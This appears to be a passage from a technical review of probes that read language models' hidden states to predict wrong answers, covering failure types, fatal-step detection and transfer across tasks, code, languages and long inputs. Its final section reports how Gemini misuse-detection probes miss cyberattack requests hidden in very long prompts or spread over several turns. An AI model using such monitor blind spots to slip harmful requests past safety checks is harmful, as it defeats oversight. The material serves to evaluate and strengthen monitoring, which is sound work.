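| Kind of failure | Share of wrong attempts, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong attempts, 8B | Missed, 8B |
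|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model's ability | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| Recoverable | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

The probe works best on the rarest kind of failed attempt. Restarting could also have saved many of the attempts lost at one step, but for the larger model the probe flagged fewer than a fifth of these. Length and difficulty explain only part of the difference in detection. After adjustment for these and two other variables, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss the larger model's attempts lost at one step than its recoverable ones. For the smaller model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth counting.

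A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. For wrong attempts, it was trained to predict the share of continuations from each point that succeeded. On the larger model, the first probe scored an attempt lost at one step above a recoverable one 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The second probe was slightly worse at predicting whether answers were right. The two probes also differ in design and training schedule, so the experiment doesn't prove that the labels caused the reversal. It does show that the hidden states don't make the first probe's error inevitable.

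An operator can't distinguish these failures by the scores alone. To find out which ones pass the threshold, a team can sample wrong answers that passed it and have the model continue each one from several points. This takes too much compute to do for every answer but is practical for an audit.

### Why final answers teach an average

Training labels every step of a right attempt 1 and every step of a wrong attempt 0. Attempts that the probe can't distinguish at some point can still end differently, and the score that minimises the loss is then their average success rate. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that every such attempt still has an even chance, or that half of them are bound to succeed and the other half are bound to fail.

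The label also doesn't record why an attempt failed, which line contains the error, or whether a fresh attempt would have worked. If a solution that fails because of a sign error looks like the many fluent solutions that reach the right answer, the probe will give it their high average score.

Errors that a model makes consistently are also hard to recognise. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers from the hidden states of just one answer. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Carmichael's probes also performed close to chance on confidently stated falsehoods.

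Repeated sampling won't expose a consistent error, because the samples agree. The operator also sees a high score, so only an outside check, such as an answer key or a search, shows the mistake. Probes can still help if the right answer turns up occasionally. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick one of the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories of questions, including ones that the model usually got wrong.

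### Finding the step where an answer was lost

A probe that located the fatal step would let a system back up and retry from there. The median fatal step comes 70% of the way through an attempt for the smaller Qwen3 model and 75% for the larger one, so always guessing the same fraction of the attempt is a strong baseline.

On 2,289 attempts by the smaller model, this rule came within two steps of the right place 46.9% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the step, and it averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states may add a little information. On the larger model, the only type of probe tested scored 40 to 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

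The step the probe highlights is roughly right almost half the time, so an operator could mistake it for real insight. Comparing the probe with the length rule on the same attempts would correct that impression. To test a single case, an operator can have the model continue from just before and just after the highlighted step.

These results come from one model family and one subject. The software recorded positions incorrectly, so in about half the attempts the hidden state for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers think noisy labels matter more for the search for the fatal step. Two rounds of labelling had 815 attempts in common and disagreed about the kind of failure in 84 of them.

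The continuations were also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts had about 16,000, so some attempts counted as beyond the model's ability may only have needed more tokens. The pattern of missed failures remained after known grading errors were corrected. Nobody measured which kinds of failure the text classifier misses, so the pattern may not be specific to hidden states.

### New kinds of question

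All the errors so far occur on the kind of question that the probe saw in training. On a new kind of question, the probe's score can become useless, as it did when the trivia probes were applied to word problems. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. Their probes read the last token of the answer itself, such as the end of "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct to 0.85, from 0.71 at the last token of the whole response.

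Most probes still had an AUROC above 0.5 on the other datasets, which may reflect a general signal of truth, but output confidence, which needs no training, did about as well in nearly every case. The probes did better than output confidence mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that the signal might be reversed. This makes the results generous, because an operator without labels wouldn't know to reverse the signal.

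Several later papers also found that probes transfer poorly between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks have little in common, and that combining several probes didn't make them transfer reliably. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained on competition mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on the ARC-Challenge reasoning questions, although probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself reached only 0.63 to 0.69.

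Probes can also transfer between two datasets in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses probes to predict whether a model will endorse its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, but one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.587 on MNLI.

*DRIFT* (2026), however, reports strong transfer among four datasets for a detector on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with the layer fixed in advance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes for true statements still work when the statements are negated. They failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but worked on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. More capable models may therefore represent truth more consistently, though negation is a much smaller change than a new task.

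*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model has both general and task-specific directions for truth, which would reconcile these findings. A probe trained on one task can rely on a direction that works only for that task, while training on several tasks favours directions that work on all of them. Joint training restored strong performance where probes trained on a single type of truth had transferred poorly. But the joint training data covered every type in the test, so this doesn't show that the probe would work on a new type.

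On an unfamiliar task, a probe's scores may have an ordinary spread even though the answers it flags are wrong no more often than the rest. Before deployment, a team can check for this by leaving one whole dataset out of training and comparing the probe with the model's output confidence on that dataset. Once the new task arrives, the team can tell whether the probe works on it only by labeling a random sample of the model's answers.

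### New benchmarks and programming languages

Code allows a more controlled test because a researcher can change the programming language while keeping the problems the same. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with Python, C++ and Java. They also moved probes between two Python benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries).

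Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote up to ten different solutions per problem and then judged each one with a single "yes" or "no". The probe read the hidden state at that point. One version of the probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests, and the other predicted whether the model's verdict was right. The two targets differ when, for example, the model correctly rejects a faulty program.

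The table gives AUROCs. Both benchmark columns use test problems from LiveCodeBench. The probe was trained on LiveCodeBench in the first column and on BigCodeBench in the second.

| Target | Model | Predictor | Same language | New language | Same benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Program | Qwen3-Coder | Output confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
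| Program | GPT-OSS | Probe | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Program | GPT-OSS | Output confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | Output confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Verdict | GPT-OSS | Probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Verdict | GPT-OSS | Output confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Probes for the verdict fell to chance on the new benchmark. Probes for the program kept some predictive power there but did worse than output confidence. In a new language, they kept at most a small lead over output confidence.

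Output confidence looks stable partly because it has only one setting to fit and both averages in the comparison cover the same three languages, so the averages could hardly differ. Its AUROC still varies by language. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, it was 0.61 in Python and 0.69 in Java.

The program probes transfer largely because they detect hard problems. When comparing two solutions to the same problem in a new language, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder in familiar languages, a probe given the problem but none of the code scored 0.89, the same as a probe given both.

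Campos and colleagues also tried restricting the probe to the part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict. They searched for six directions where copying a state's position from one program to another also transfers the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the score of a probe on these six numbers fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 in a new language, while a probe on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61. The chosen directions had no such advantage for GPT-OSS or for predicting whether programs are correct. Choosing directions that the model uses may therefore make a probe more robust, but not reliably.

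An operator can check the probe on code without human graders. Running the tests on a random sample of programs in the new language labels each one as correct or incorrect, although tests can miss errors. The operator should then compute the AUROC of both the probe and output confidence, over all programs and among solutions to the same problem.

### New human languages

Changing the human language can damage the ranking less. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The probe reads a weighted average of all layers at the answer's last token. The questions come from MKQA, a set of factual questions, and Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU that the researchers converted to open questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B.

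| Test language | MKQA accuracy | MKQA AUROC | MKQA ECE | Global-MMLU accuracy | Global-MMLU AUROC | Global-MMLU ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
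| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The ranking remained good on Global-MMLU and in most languages on MKQA. Across all pairs of languages, it generally got worse as the languages grew less related. The probes transferred better between languages than they do between tasks, perhaps because the task stayed the same. Earlier work also suggests that a model's middle layers represent different languages in similar ways, and removing those layers reduced the probe's performance most.

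Calibration is a separate problem. Kyriakou and colleagues found that it depends on how close the model's accuracy is in the two languages, as one would expect from a change in base rate. But a change in base rate can't be the main explanation for the ECE of 0.42 in Russian on Global-MMLU. Accuracy fell only from 27% in French to 22% in Russian, and correcting for that change moves no score by more than about 0.07. If all the scores were too high, they averaged about 0.64 for answers that were right 22% of the time. The probe's Brier score was 0.39, worse than the 0.17 it would have got by always predicting 22%. Reading the last token of the question instead halved the ECE to 0.21 and lowered the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.68.

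Pooling all languages could hide a gap between the probe's average score and the model's accuracy in a single language. Comparing the two on labelled answers in each language reveals the gap, and Platt scaling for that language can then correct much of it. The probe's ranking of answers also needs to be compared with the ranking by output confidence, because on Japanese MKQA questions the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the probe.

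The study covers two 8-billion-parameter models, short answers and mostly European languages. A GPT-4.1 model graded the answers, and its agreement with native speakers was lowest for Japanese.

### Longer inputs

Inputs can also change in form while the task stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tuned the alarm thresholds on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in prompts full of computer code, typically hundreds of thousands of tokens long. These probes don't detect wrong answers, but the effect of length could also apply to correctness probes.

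| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, which weights tokens by relevance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

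The linear probe fails because it averages over the whole prompt. A request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about 0.1% of the average, so the code around it determines the score. A probe that uses the maximum token score has the opposite problem (last row). It flags most harmless prompts, because at least one of so many tokens is likely to score high by accident.

Adding long prompts to the training data solved the problem but made training take 22 times as much compute. Using the highest average over ten tokens worked almost as well without the extra compute. Neither change eliminated every error. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

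On long prompts, the linear probe would raise almost no alarms, which an operator could mistake for a low rate of misuse. A team can test for missed misuse by inserting known harmful requests into prompts of different lengths and counting how many the probe flags, along with its false alarms on harmless prompts of the same lengths.

Some correctness probes also average hidden states over all the tokens so far, as Kirin's does, and could miss a brief mistake in a long answer in the same way. Kramár and colleagues didn't test that. The equivalent check is to group labelled answers by length and compute the AUROC and the share of missed errors in each group.
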